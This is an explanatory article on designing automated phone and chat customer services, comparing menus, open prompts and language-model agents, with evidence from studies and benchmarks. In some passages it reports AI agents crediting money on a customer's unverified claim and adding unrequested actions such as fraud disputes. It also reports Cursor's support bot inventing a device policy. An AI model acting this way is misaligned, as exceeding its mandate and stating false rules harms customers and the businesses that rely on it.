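# When automated language systems should restrict what users can say or hand over to a person

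## How automated phone and chat services take requests

An automated customer service answers calls or messages in place of a company's staff, or before staff pick them up. The telephone version is called interactive voice response (IVR), which callers operate by pressing keys or speaking, and the written version is called a chatbot. These services mostly complete routine business, such as a balance enquiry, without an employee and send everything else to an employee who can deal with it.

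At each turn, the service can let the customer say anything, offer a limited set of answers, or pass the conversation to a person. What it can do with the answer has changed a great deal since the first touch-tone menus. The change is clear in how services handle a customer who doesn't recognise a charge on a card statement and wants to dispute it, which means asking the bank to investigate and return the money.

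### Keypad menus

In the oldest design, the service reads out a list of options and waits for the caller to enter a digit. W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), a standard language for writing phone services, describes such a service as a "conversational finite state machine". The caller is always in exactly one state, and only the inputs listed for that state move the caller to another.

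Our customer might hear options for balances, payments and lost cards, and have to guess which one covers a strange charge. Susan Boyce of AT&T Labs wrote in *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications* that these menus are hard to use partly because callers have to remember which arbitrary number goes with each action. She added that long menus overwhelm people, so designers group functions under broad labels, and callers can't tell which group holds the one they want. The speech consultant Deborah Dahl, in Speech Technology Magazine's *Natural Language Processing*, recalled phoning a service to cancel an appointment. It offered seven options, some with up to four suboptions, and none mentioned cancelling. Dahl hung up, called again and tried "scheduling an appointment", which was right.

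The system can do only what a designer has attached to each key, such as playing a recording, collecting an account number, or connecting the call to a department. If nobody built a branch for disputes, callers can't raise one through the system. Callers also press a key to reach a person. In one of W3C's sample menus, that key is 0, but each company decides whether its own menu has such a key and whether to mention it.

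In a *transfer*, which companies also call a handoff or escalation, a person takes over the conversation from the system. *Deferral* is broader and covers any way of leaving a decision to a person, including cases where the system asks someone a question or waits for approval and then continues on its own.

### Directed speech

Speech recognition at first let callers say words instead of pressing digits. A *directed prompt* is a question that names or implies the acceptable answers. *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Witt and Williams, 2003) gives a banking example in which the caller may say "check balances, transfer funds or order checks". Each prompt has a grammar, the set of words and phrases that the recogniser will accept at that point. Callers no longer have to match numbers to actions, but none of the options in this example fits a caller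 with a disputed charge.

A caller can give a proper answer that falls outside the system's grammar, the set of phrases it recognizes. In a sample form from the VoiceXML standard, the system asks what kind of credit card the caller has but accepts only Visa, MasterCard and American Express. When the caller answers "Discover", the system replies, "I did not understand what you said."

Directed prompts, keypads, forms and chatbot buttons are all *restricted input* because they limit what the user can enter. What the system may do has changed little since the keypad. Users now reach a person by saying a word or phrase (AT&T's prompt for placing calls ended with "operator now") or after repeated failures. A system might repeat the question after the first failure, give more help after the second and transfer the caller after the third.

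In all of this the system has the *initiative*, meaning it steers the dialogue. In a *mixed-initiative* dialogue, the user and the system take turns steering. *Planning the dialog*, a developer guide from the speech recogniser maker Nuance, gives the example of a caller who asks to reserve a flight from New York to Chicago on July 3rd in a single sentence. The system fills in the items it finds there and asks only for what is missing. This requires a larger and more complex grammar, and more utterances fall outside it.

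### Open speech routing

An *open prompt*, such as "How may I help you?", invites users to word their requests however they like. AT&T built its experimental system around that question and named the system after it. In *How May I Help You?*, Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999) described the aim as a machine that acts on "what people actually say, in contrast to what one would like them to say."

The system sorts each utterance into one of 15 kinds of request without understanding whole sentences. It looks for phrases that, in recorded calls, went with one kind more than with the others. A caller who says "I just made a call to a wrong telephone number" probably wants a credit. If the recogniser turns "wrong" into "long", the phrase "I just made" still points to the same request. Boyce reported that the system classified 97% of requests correctly even when the recogniser got 32% of the words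 wrong. It could do so because requests contain this kind of redundancy.

One of Boyce's examples, "I don't understand this charge on my bill," is almost exactly our customer's request. In that design, the system should route the call to a customer-service agent. The open prompt saves the customer from searching the menu but does nothing about the charge. Callers can say nearly anything, but the system still picks from a short list of destinations, and it sends disputes to a person.

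The speech scientist Bernhard Suhm writes in Speech Technology Magazine's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* that many callers answer an open prompt with something like "I have a question about my bill", which is too vague to route precisely, so the system has to ask a narrower question. Suhm also estimated that sending a call to the wrong place adds one to three minutes, because the first agent has to work out that the call belongs elsewhere and the caller then has to wait and explain everything again. Whether callers do better with an open prompt than with a menu depends a good deal on who is calling.

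### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes replies to what a user types or says. When it is connected to *tools*, which are functions that read or change a company's records, it becomes an agent and can do much of the work that earlier systems left to staff. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents in a simulated bank. Another language model plays the customer, following a script at important points and improvising the rest.

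The customer may type anything. The agent starts with 14 tools and can find another 51 only by searching the bank's 698 internal documents. Before filing a dispute, it must verify the customer's identity by matching two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. It then files the dispute in the bank's database itself, without needing anyone at the bank.

Here, written instructions determine when a customer can reach a person. The agent should transfer only when no available action would solve the problem, and should ask the customer first. If a customer wants a human for something the agent could do, the agent should offer its own help and may transfer after the fourth request. Under the telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark in the same series, the agent must deny requests that break the policy and transfer "if and only if" a request lies outside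 its possible actions. Pressing 0 connects a caller regardless of the problem, whereas these rules require the model to judge whether it can solve the problem.

Many agents mishandled tasks involving disputed transactions. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order they came. In another task, the agent files the dispute correctly and the system lists it as under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, and many agents applied the credits without checking.

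When Shi and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model completed on a first attempt 25.5% of the tasks, which were chosen to be hard. Frontier models already scored above 80% on the series' simpler airline, retail and telecom tasks. Later that year, *τ-knowledge* (2026), a report from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, gave GPT-5.5 a score of 37.4%. At the start of December, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a public leaderboard for the same banking tasks, was 51.3%, about double the best score in March.

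### Two ways to get a request wrong

All four designs can fail to understand a customer in two ways. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, define a *non-understanding* as a turn from which the system obtains no interpretation, as with the "Discover" answer above. In a *misunderstanding*, the system obtains a wrong interpretation, as when a caller says "Thursday morning" and the recogniser returns "Friday morning".

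After a non-understanding, the program has an empty result, and a designer can have it respond in any way, such as by asking another question, giving an example or transferring the user. A misunderstanding is harder to handle because the program has a day of the week that looks just like a correct one, so it goes on to book the room. The VoiceXML standard defines a "nomatch" event for input that the system did not recognise, but no event for input that it recognised wrongly. A platform could not raise such an event, because if it could detect the error, it would no longer be making it.

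Designers use indirect checks instead. The recogniser gives each result a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a service can ask for confirmation when the score is low. It can also read everything back before acting. Both checks can miss errors. In the standard's credit-card dialogue, the caller keys in fifteen digits, the system reads back sixteen, and the caller answers "Yes". This is surely an editing mistake, but real callers presumably confirm similar errors.

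Misunderstandings were common in the older systems. Bohus and Rudnicky had 46 people reserve conference rooms by phone through a mixed-initiative system and collected 8,278 user turns. Non-understandings made up 17.0% of the turns and misunderstandings 13.5%, so nearly half the understanding errors gave the system no sign that anything was wrong. The rates were much higher for non-native speakers of English, at 25.2% and 22.5%. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) reports a similar pattern. The assistants performed a different task from the one requested in 40 cases and put wrong details into an appointment in 33, but gave only 11 explicit error messages.

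Fluent language models could shift this balance further. A grammar rejects any phrase not on its list, while a language model can produce a plausible reading of nearly any sentence, so non-understandings should become rare. Misunderstandings should also fall as models improve, but there is no particular reason to expect them to fall as fast. As a made-up example, suppose a new system cut the room-reservation figures to 1% non-understandings and 4% misunderstandings. Failures would drop from about thirty in a hundred turns to five, but four of those five would give no sign that anything had gone wrong, compared with fewer than half of failures before.

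This is still a hypothesis. A model can ask a clarifying question or say that it is unsure, and if it reliably did so before making a mistake, the hypothesis would be false. The banking benchmark gives the hypothesis some weak support. About 23% of the failures that Shi and colleagues analysed involved poor searching or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several without asking. But the customers were simulated and the tasks were deliberately difficult, so the share of silent failures in a live service could be quite different.

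The agent that paid out on the customer's word fits neither definition. It interpreted the request correctly but took the wrong action, and this failure also gave no signal.

### Success, time and harm

The obvious standard for comparing designs is task success, meaning whether customers get what they came for. In the room-reservation study, 75.1% of sessions succeeded. Witt and Williams say their commercial systems are optimised first for task completion and second for the time it takes, and most customers would probably rank the two the same way.

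Companies often track a number that is easier to collect, the *containment rate*, which is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not anyone solved the problem. A customer who calls about a strange card charge and hangs up at the third menu counts as contained. Suhm argued for following each call to its end and crediting the system with the seconds of agent time it saves. By that measure, a system gets credit for taking down an account number before an agent picks up, but not for leaving a caller without help.

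Some tests of language models still treat every transfer to a person as a failure. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how agents cope when customers change their minds, for example by moving from recent transactions to a dispute. An agent "recovers" only if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human. An agent that has no means of handling the dispute is therefore marked as failing to recover when it correctly transfers the customer.

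Wrong actions did less harm when automated services could do little. A wrong turn in a menu wastes a few minutes, though even then Nuance advised developers to have callers confirm their choices before committing them to a database. An agent with banking tools can cancel a card or issue credits. Sierra reports that many models complete the expected actions and then add unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. Success rates are a poor measure of the harm such errors do. The banking benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that leaves a valid dispute unfiled gets the same failing score as one that pays out on a false claim.

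## Open questions compared with menus and keypads

Around 2000, companies began to replace phone menus with open questions. Witt and Williams wrote that people widely expected this to make callers happier, shorten calls and help callers complete more tasks. In trials on live callers, open questions did better than a menu at a telephone company, much worse on an electronics company's support line, and about equally well on a human resources line for a company's own employees. Much of the difference between these results depended on who was calling and what the menu said.

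### A telephone company's customers

In 2002, Suhm and colleagues compared a touch-tone menu with an open question on live calls. They worked at BBN Technologies, which sold call-routing software, so they had an interest in the result. The usability firm Human Factors International described the study in its newsletter. The touch-tone menu was used by 95,904 callers. The system asked another 3,759, picked at random, to say briefly why they were calling. It looked for key words in each answer and sent the caller to an agent or an automated service.

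Routing took 16.5 seconds on average with the open question and 35.9 seconds with the menu, even though the speech system had to repeat its question more often. With the open question, 88.5% of callers gave a reason for calling, while 75.1% of touch-tone callers chose an option from the menu. The other touch-tone callers immediately pressed 0 to leave the menu.

The difference in accuracy was smaller. The software identified the topic correctly 78% of the time, which the newsletter compares with 70–75% for the first choice in a well-designed touch-tone system. The touch-tone figure seems to be typical of the industry rather than a measurement of this particular menu.

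The 78% may also leave some callers out. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* gives more detail on a BBN trial with the same accuracy. In that trial, 91% of callers answered the open question, and the software rejected 14% of the answers as unreliable. If the 78% applies only to the answers it accepted, the software understood about 61 of every 100 callers on the first try. The same calculation for the touch-tone menu (three quarters of callers choosing something, 70–75% of them correctly) gives 53 to 56. The open question is still ahead, but not by much, and some of the people who pressed 0 presumably got the agent they wanted.

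Routing errors matter more than the time callers spend listening to options. A caller who reached the wrong agent lost about 164 seconds, while the open question saved about 19 seconds per call, so misrouting an extra 12 callers in every hundred would have cancelled out the savings. This didn't happen at BBN's client, where the newsletter reports fewer misrouted calls with the open question, but it easily could with a less accurate system.

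### Electronics customers and company employees

Witt and Williams ran two comparisons with real callers and without recognition errors. On the electronics company's support line, a hidden person decided what the system had "recognised" (a Wizard-of-Oz study). On the human resources line, a person listened to each answer and judged whether it gave enough information to route the call.

The electronics customers called rarely and had no clear idea what the service offered. The directed prompt offered them a choice of tech support, repairs, product information or store locations. The open prompt began with "What can I help you with?", paused for 2.5 seconds and then listed the same options. Witt and Williams also tried three greetings and counted how many callers gave a usable answer the first time they spoke.

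| Greeting | Directed prompt | Open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello, welcome" | 47% | 31% |
| The same, plus a short identifying sound | 54% | 36% |
| The same, plus the assistant's name and a notice that the service had changed | 67% | 46% |

Across all three greetings, about 54% of the 577 callers who heard the directed prompt gave a usable answer, compared with 37% of the 157 who heard the open one. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. But the longer greeting raised the results by 15 to 20 points, about as much as the choice of prompt did, perhaps because callers needed a few seconds to realise they were talking to a machine.

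The two prompts also failed in different ways. Between 18% and 36% of callers who got the open prompt were obviously confused and said things like "Hello?", compared with 2% to 4% of those who got the directed prompt. Callers who got the directed prompt were more likely to say nothing.

The 2.5-second pause probably explains part of the confusion, because a silent phone line can sound like a dropped call. Only the first response counted, so a caller who said "Hello?" and then picked an option from the list was still recorded as a failure. Witt and Williams also suspected that the wording "What can I help you with?" led some callers to just name a product. When they counted those answers as usable, the gap shrank, but the directed prompt still did better.

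On the human resources line, employees of a large US telecommunications company called about things like web passwords and direct deposit. This time, the directed menu and the open question "what would you like to do?" performed almost equally. The menu got a usable answer from 71% of callers, and the open question got one from 72% or 73%, depending on where the examples came in the prompt. A different open wording, "please tell me the reason for your call", got one from 67%.

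In Witt and Williams's study, the open prompt's large disadvantage among electronics customers disappeared among employees. Their numbers don't really support their further conclusion that open prompts are more successful with callers who know the service, because each version had fewer than 200 callers and a gap of one or two points could easily be chance.

Another test from the same period suggests that the distinction between open and directed prompts is too coarse. Williams, Shaw and colleagues (2003), in *Preference, perception, and task completion of open, menu-based, and directed prompts*, had each participant try two designs for a consumer retail company's phone line. One directed design scored highest on both preference and task completion, but another directed design was the least popular of all. The open design had the lowest completion score.

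In *A Comparison of Dialog Strategies for Call Routing*, Williams and Witt then studied two kinds of service, using both real callers and test participants. Menus drew a high rate of usable first answers in both services, while the rate for open questions varied a lot. When people didn't know how the task was organised, they did best with a directed design and liked it best, although it didn't give the shortest calls. These papers share authors and probably some data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

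### Why the results disagree

A menu requires callers to recognise their problem in the company's words. In Speech Technology Magazine, Suhm gave the example of customers who want to disconnect their service because they can no longer afford it. Some will pick "moving" from the menu and some will pick "other".

This problem is worse in technical support. *Technical Support Dialog Systems* (Acomb, Bloom and colleagues, 2007) points out that some callers don't understand a question about whether their problem lies in hardware, software or networking. Some internet customers can't tell their modem from their router. They know they can't get on the web, and they called to find out why. An open question lets them describe the symptom and leaves the diagnosis to the system.

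But callers can only answer an open question if they know roughly what the service can do for them. Employees calling human resources usually do, but someone calling an electronics company for the first time may not know whether they have reached a repair desk, a shop or a switchboard. Witt and Williams cite an earlier banking experiment that shows how much callers want to be told their options. None of its prompts listed them, and in the directed version 69% of participants asked for help on their first turn.

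Menus also compare better with open questions when callers already know the menu. *The money talks interactive speech technology assessment* (Springer, Basson and colleagues, 1995) tested several speech designs on callers to a financial information service that already used touch-tone, with a hidden person standing in for the recogniser. Of the callers who used the speech systems, 85.5% completed at least one service, but speech had no clear advantage over the keypad. Simple keywords also seemed to work better than natural language. Regular callers had probably learned which keys to press, so an open question would have helped them little.

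The number of options also matters. The electronics line had four broad options, which a recording can read out in a few seconds. Suhm reported that BBN's open question helped even with only eight destinations. The cable television system that Acomb and colleagues trained recognised 79 symptoms, and reading them all out at two seconds each would take more than two and a half minutes. Splitting the list into several short menus brings back the guessing that Boyce described.

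Open questions may not work well for unusual requests, because the software learns from past calls and has few examples of rare problems. Suhm described a system that sorted calls into more than 40 reasons for calling. It classified almost all of the ten most common reasons correctly at least half the time, but could do very badly on rare ones. Menus can also make services for rare requests hard to reach. At one company, just under 1% of callers wanted to order a telephone directory, but only 0.1% of calls reached the automated service for it, because the menus leading to it were so complicated.

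A menu's wording can also affect how well it works. Speech Technology Magazine's *VUI Study Finds Simpler Is Better* (2008) reports a live test at SpeechCycle, a company that built automated phone support. The original menu had a long introduction before its six options, and one of the researchers said most people just chose the last thing they heard. The team tried two replacements, with 9,000 to 10,000 calls for each version. One split the options across two menus, and callers often asked for "something else" even when the first menu had listed what they wanted. The other put the same options in a single menu without the introduction, and it worked best.

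The SpeechCycle team also found that getting more callers to name their problem did not directly lead to more completed calls. This is a reason to be cautious about the results from the electronics and human resources lines, because Witt and Williams measured only whether the first answer was usable. Callers who can name their problem right away may simply have easier problems.

Small changes to an open question seem to matter less. Acomb and colleagues randomly assigned 21,491 calls to an internet support line to one of three versions: an open question alone, an open question followed by examples, or an open question followed by an offer to list the choices. The version with examples worked best, but raised the share of calls the system handled automatically by only 0.68 percentage points. On the human resources line, it made no visible difference whether callers heard examples before the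 question or after a pause.

By 2012, companies could run tests like these continuously. *One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012) described 233 live experiments covering 39 million calls. The largest one listed compared ways of finding out what was wrong with a caller's television service. Suendermann and Pieraccini estimated that the best version would automate about 40,000 more calls a month than the worst. They still recommended sending a few calls to the weaker versions, because the best version can change when the callers or their problems change.

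### What better recognition changes

Many of these results come from recognisers that designers have since replaced. BBN's 78% and Suhm's finding about rare requests both came from software that matched answers to topics statistically. Acomb and colleagues' classifier, which ignored word order, chose the right symptom for 81% of the requests it was built to handle. Researchers now use language models to sort requests, as in *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones* (2025), and there is good reason to expect fewer errors. Better recognition should help open questions more than menus, because open answers vary far more.

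Better speech recognition would not have changed the result on the electronics line, where a person was already recognising what callers said. It also would not have helped with the quarter of BBN's touch-tone callers who pressed 0 before choosing anything.

A language model could still have done better with the electronics customers, for another reason. The hidden person had to follow the script even when they understood a caller perfectly, so an answer that only named a product was unusable. A system that can hold a conversation would ask what was wrong with the product, and could tell someone who said "Hello?" what the service was for. The electronics result is good evidence that strangers struggle with a bare open question, but weaker evidence that they would struggle with an open conversation.

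### Speed, errors and what people like

*How can I help you?* (Oesterreich, Anton and colleagues, 2022) compared open and menu-based speech, with the same 205 participants using both. The task was to phone a fictional adventure company, book a canoe trip for seven people on August 12, and then change the booking to five.

The open version took 135 seconds on average and the menu version 184. Callers to the open version could give the activity, date and group size in one sentence, but few did. Williams and Witt had also found that callers rarely give more than one piece of information at a time, so most of the time saved probably came from shorter prompts.

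People made more errors with the open version, averaging 1.46 compared with 1.07 for the menu version. Slightly fewer completed both tasks, 187 of the 205 with the open version compared with 197 with the menu version. Oesterreich and colleagues call the difference in completion significant, but the test they report gives a p-value above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference could be due to chance.

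Even so, 69% of participants preferred the open version, and on average they rated its responses as more accurate, although the logs showed they were less accurate. Lai and Lee (2002), in *Choosing speech or touchtone modality for navigation*, found a similar split when 16 people retrieved messages by phone. The keypad was faster and more successful, yet most participants preferred speech. A satisfaction survey therefore can't replace a count of completed tasks, because people can prefer a design that they do worse with.

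Participants in the canoe experiment also had instructions for what to book, so they didn't face the main difficulty of a real call, which is working out whether the company can help or what name it uses for the problem. The experiment is better evidence about convenience than about whether customers find the right service.

### Older callers

In the canoe experiment, 18 of the 24 participants aged 45 to 65 preferred the menu version, while 135 of the 181 younger participants preferred the open one. Oesterreich and colleagues suggest that older people are more used to menus and may feel less confident with new technology. No participant was over 65, and 24 people is a small sample for conclusions about a generation.

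A 2002 experiment by Delude, also described by Human Factors International, compared 22 university students with 22 older adults. Each person tried one task on each of six phone systems, five touch-tone and one voice-controlled. At least five of the six tasks were completed by 82% of the students and 32% of the older adults. Half of the older adults completed only one or two.

The students and the older participants had much the same problems, such as confusing options and recordings that went too fast, but only the students usually recovered from their mistakes. Participants who couldn't keep up with the options made errors they couldn't undo.

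The voice system had the highest success rate of the six, even though it required more choices than four of the other five. The older group preferred menus in the canoe experiment, but that experiment compared two speech systems, while Delude compared speech with a keypad, so the results need not conflict. Older callers may well want to hear their options and then find it easier to say one than to press a key. However, Delude's study included only one voice system, so that system's success could have come from something else about its design.

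### Digits, noise and privacy

Keypads have an advantage over speech for account numbers because a key press produces a definite digit. In BBN's field studies, Suhm found that callers entered digits correctly 80–90% of the time by keypad and 60–75% of the time by speech. Callers kept using the keypad for digits even after the novelty of speech had worn off.

Long numbers are hard for a recogniser because it has to get every digit right. If it recognises 97% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it will get a ten-digit number right only about 74% of the time.

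The keypad's advantage may not extend to computer keyboards. In *A Comparison of Speech and Typed Input*, Hauptmann and Rudnicky had people enter strings of digits into a computer by voice and by keyboard, and found speech preferable for longer strings.

Digit recognition has also improved a great deal. A columnist in Speech Technology Magazine's *Improving Customer Service with Speech* dictated about 100 ten-digit numbers to a recogniser without a single error, and recommended speech even for services that take only numbers. This was an informal test by one person, and someone with a different accent or a worse phone line might get worse results. A recogniser that gets up to about 3% of numbers wrong could also get all 100 right by chance. Still, Suhm's figures for spoken digits clearly come from an older generation of recognisers.

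Restricting the answer still has some advantage. A recogniser that expects exactly nine digits can rule out everything else it might have heard. Speech Technology Magazine's *The Challenges and Evolution of Modern Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes newer cloud systems that accept open answers without a list of permitted phrases, but treats information with a fixed pattern, such as a vehicle registration number, as a special case.

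Some reasons to offer a keypad don't depend on average accuracy. A caller on a train may not want to say a card number out loud. Suhm also noted that background noise and strong accents make spoken answers harder to recognise. Neither affects key presses, so a keypad could spare non-native speakers some of the trouble they had in the room-reservation study, although they would still have to understand the recorded options.

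A reader of Human Factors International's newsletter pointed out that callers using a mobile phone's keypad have to take the handset away from their ear to press the keys, and may then miss the next instruction.

Suhm recommended offering both, and the callers he surveyed strongly preferred having the choice. But when callers choose for themselves, comparing the two groups is weak evidence of which method works better. Ortel (1995), in *Observed long-term changes in customer calling patterns in a telephone application*, followed an automated operator service that used speech recognition for callers who didn't use the keypad. Over four years, keypad use grew while success on keypad calls fell from 82% to 66%, probably because less confident callers had started using the keypad rather than because it had become harder to use. Success on speech calls rose from 16% to only 21%, a low rate that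 reflects conditions in the early 1990s more than speech itself.

### Buttons and typed text

A chatbot can show a set of buttons, a text box, or both. Buttons avoid the worst feature of a phone menu, since users can read even eight options at a glance and look back at them instead of having to listen to each one. So the time that open questions saved on BBN's phone line is a poor guide to how much time a text box would save in a chat.

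The problem of finding the right category carries over to screens much better. Someone who can no longer afford their service will hesitate between "moving" and "other" there too. A text box removes speech recognition errors, but a typed request can be just as vague as a spoken one.

People may also feel more in control with buttons. *How SAP/ERP AI Chatbots Can Boost Your Sales and Customer Satisfaction*, a post by the AI company Width.ai, draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, to argue that visible choices give users more control over how they turn an intention into a result. This seems plausible when one of the buttons matches the user's request, but otherwise the user can only ask through the text box. The post is marketing for chatbots, and the phone studies give good reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence that people complete their tasks.

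## Free wording combined with a fixed set of actions

A service can let customers say anything and still have only a short list of things it can do. Restricted input limits what the user may enter, while a *restriction of actions* limits what the system may send, change or connect, whatever the user enters. A keypad menu does both. A text box connected to six departments restricts only the actions. A customer can describe a strange card charge in three paragraphs, but the system must still send them to one of the six departments.

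When customers can use their own words but the system can only take actions from a fixed list, customers don't have to search through a menu, and the company can read the whole list beforehand to see the worst thing the system could do.

### The first open question

Early open-prompt phone services combined free wording with a fixed set of actions. According to Speech Technology's *But Is It Natural?*, usually only the first question was open, and an ordinary directed dialogue handled the rest of the call. Many designers thought they needed tens of thousands of recorded utterances, each tagged with the correct route, to send 85–90% of calls to the right place.

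The list of routes was hard to change. Adding a route required new recordings and tags, and days or weeks could pass before the software sent calls there accurately. Advertising campaigns also brought new words into calls, so the software needed regular updates even when the routes stayed the same.

Callers couldn't see the list, so when a prompt gave several examples, they tended to treat them as the only options. Someone who wanted to check a balance might hear "pay my bill", decide it was close enough and end up in the wrong place. Many designers therefore gave only one example. SpeechCycle let callers ask for a list of choices and still accepted free wording after the list was read out. Callers got confused when a system accepted their own words at one moment and rejected them at the next.

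### Routing over a phone menu

A language model can match a customer's request to a menu option without recorded calls. *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones* (October 2025) tested this on an invented telecom company's menu with 23 end points, such as checking a balance (1-1), disputing a charge (1-4) and speaking to a billing representative (1-9). The model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the menu and one customer request, and had to reply with only a key sequence.

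One version of the instructions described the menu with all its branches, as a caller would encounter it, and the other listed the 23 complete paths with a short description of each. A second model wrote ten requests for each end point, 230 in all, then reworded each one three times, adding filler words and small grammatical mistakes.

| What the model received | 230 original requests | All 920 requests |
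|---|---|---|
| List of complete paths | 89.13% correct | 86.52% correct |
| Menu with branches | 81.30% correct | 77.07% correct |

The list probably helps because the model can compare all the end points directly, instead of working through the branches and assembling the digits itself.

Even with the list of paths, about 32 of the model's 124 errors on the larger set came from a single option, "mobile device support". Each end point had 40 requests, and the model recognised only a fifth of those meant for this one. The same menu offers "call and text issues" and a mobile technical representative, and a customer whose phone won't make calls could reasonably pick any of the three. A stronger model would not fix this, because the request fits several options, so the company would have to rewrite the menu.

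The model also did badly on requests for a billing representative, perhaps because people who want to talk to someone about a bill usually mention what is wrong with it, and most billing problems have their own option. If so, the model would send some callers to an automated service when they want a person.

The 89% is only a rough guide to how this would work on a real phone line. Newer models should do better than GPT-4.1-mini, but the requests were easier than real ones. The model that wrote them was instructed to make each original request fit exactly one end point, and real callers are often vaguer.

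### Choosing among approved answers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service agent in use at a financial platform. Its list consists of the company's written answers to common questions, plus two other actions: asking a clarifying question and transferring the customer to a person. Each ordinary message goes through five steps:

1. A language model sorts the message into one of seven kinds of request and rewrites it as a search query.
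2. Search software looks for similar questions in the company's collection, by shared words and by meaning, and keeps the best 50. Meanwhile, a rule engine checks details of the customer's situation against company policy and adds any rules that apply.
3. Another program, called a reranker, sorts the 50 entries by how well they fit the request.
4. A language model reads the top entries and the rules, then chooses an answer, a clarifying question or a transfer.
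5. Ordinary program code enforces the limits. It stops the model from asking clarifying questions indefinitely and decides whether a transfer should go ahead.

The customer then receives the text of the chosen entry, sometimes with a summary written by a model.

Wu and colleagues tested the steps separately on 309 past queries. The search placed the right entry among its 50 results for about 97% of them, but the reranker put it first for only about 57%. When a language model chose from the top 20 entries, it picked the right one for about 81%, an improvement of about 25 percentage points over sending the top result. GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B were less than a percentage point apart when making this choice.

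The right entry was in the top 20 for about 95% of the queries. For roughly 14 of every 100 queries, the list included the right entry but the model chose something else. Wu and colleagues used these queries during development, so the figures are better for comparing the steps than for predicting performance.

Wu and colleagues then trained the reranker on 492 examples and the choosing model on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions. On 200 separate conversations, the share in which every turn was right rose from 86.5% to 92.5%, a difference of 12 conversations. They don't claim the difference is statistically significant.

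After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations from the new agent and 1,508 from the platform's older system, which relied on search without the company rules. They rated 89.52% of the new agent's conversations correct, compared with 79.00% of the older system's. The two groups of customers came in through different entry points, so one group may have had easier questions. The new agent also had better search and extra training, so it is unclear how much the fixed set of actions contributed.

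### Sorting fraud from scams and disputes

A customer who sees a strange charge may not know what kind of problem it is. Banks commonly send fraud (a thief used the card), scams (a con artist talked the customer into a payment) and disputes (a shop charged twice, for example) to different teams. A menu makes customers choose the category themselves, often while they are upset.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that asks customers questions over several turns, summarises the main facts and then files the case as Fraud, Scam, Dispute or Inconclusive. A separate agent looks for customers who want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability, and directs them to another route, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

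Atreya and colleagues tested the agent on about 3,000 cases, with language models playing customers based on old phone transcripts. With GPT-5, they report a 30.6% gain in accuracy over the bank's older phone menu. When the bank's own specialists tested the agent, the gain was 16.0%, which suggests that simulated customers are easier to sort than people.

The reported figures don't include the accuracy of either system or show whether the gain is in percentage points. If the old menu was right half the time, the best result could mean that the agent is right either 65% or 81% of the time. The agent is probably better than the menu, but the figures don't show how many distressed customers would still reach the wrong team.

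In its own test, more than 90% of the separate transfer agent's transfers were appropriate (precision), and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed a transfer (recall). But the test used a set of trigger phrases, and frightened customers may not use any of them.

The system also partly restricts wording. Filters block questions about the bank's internal processes and messages that aren't in English, including those from customers who switch to their first language under stress.

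### Support bots that make up rules

An agent with a fixed set of actions can still word its messages freely. NatWest's agent can only choose among four categories, but it writes its own questions and summaries, so the bank needs another filter to catch invented statements. The financial platform's agent has fewer opportunities to invent things because most of what it sends is text the company has already approved.

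The AI coding tool Cursor had a support bot without that protection in 2025. Cursor had been logging users out, and one of them asked support why. eWeek reports that the bot, signing as "Sam", replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule, and some users threatened to cancel before a co-founder corrected the error on Reddit.

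An agent that could only send approved answers would not have announced this policy, because no approved answer contained it. It might still have sent an unhelpful article about passwords, but that would have been a much smaller problem.

People often mention Cursor's bot together with Air Canada's. Fortune, for example, cites a security executive who listed both as cases of hallucination, in which a model produces false but convincing statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports a narrower conclusion.

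Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page stating that the airline did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

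Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

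The Civil Resolution Tribunal did not find that Air Canada's chatbot had made up the policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the wrong answer into a script. In that case, limiting the chatbot to fixed answers would not have helped Moffatt, because one of those answers was wrong. Fixed answers prevent a chatbot from making new false promises, but someone still has to check them for errors.

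In 2026, Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell a car that needed major repairs back to a BMW dealership in Toronto. The dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he owed on his loan. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the debt for the price, The Drive reports. The dealership put the car's value at closer to $20,000, according to Carscoops, and withdrew the offer, but reinstated it after CBC News called.

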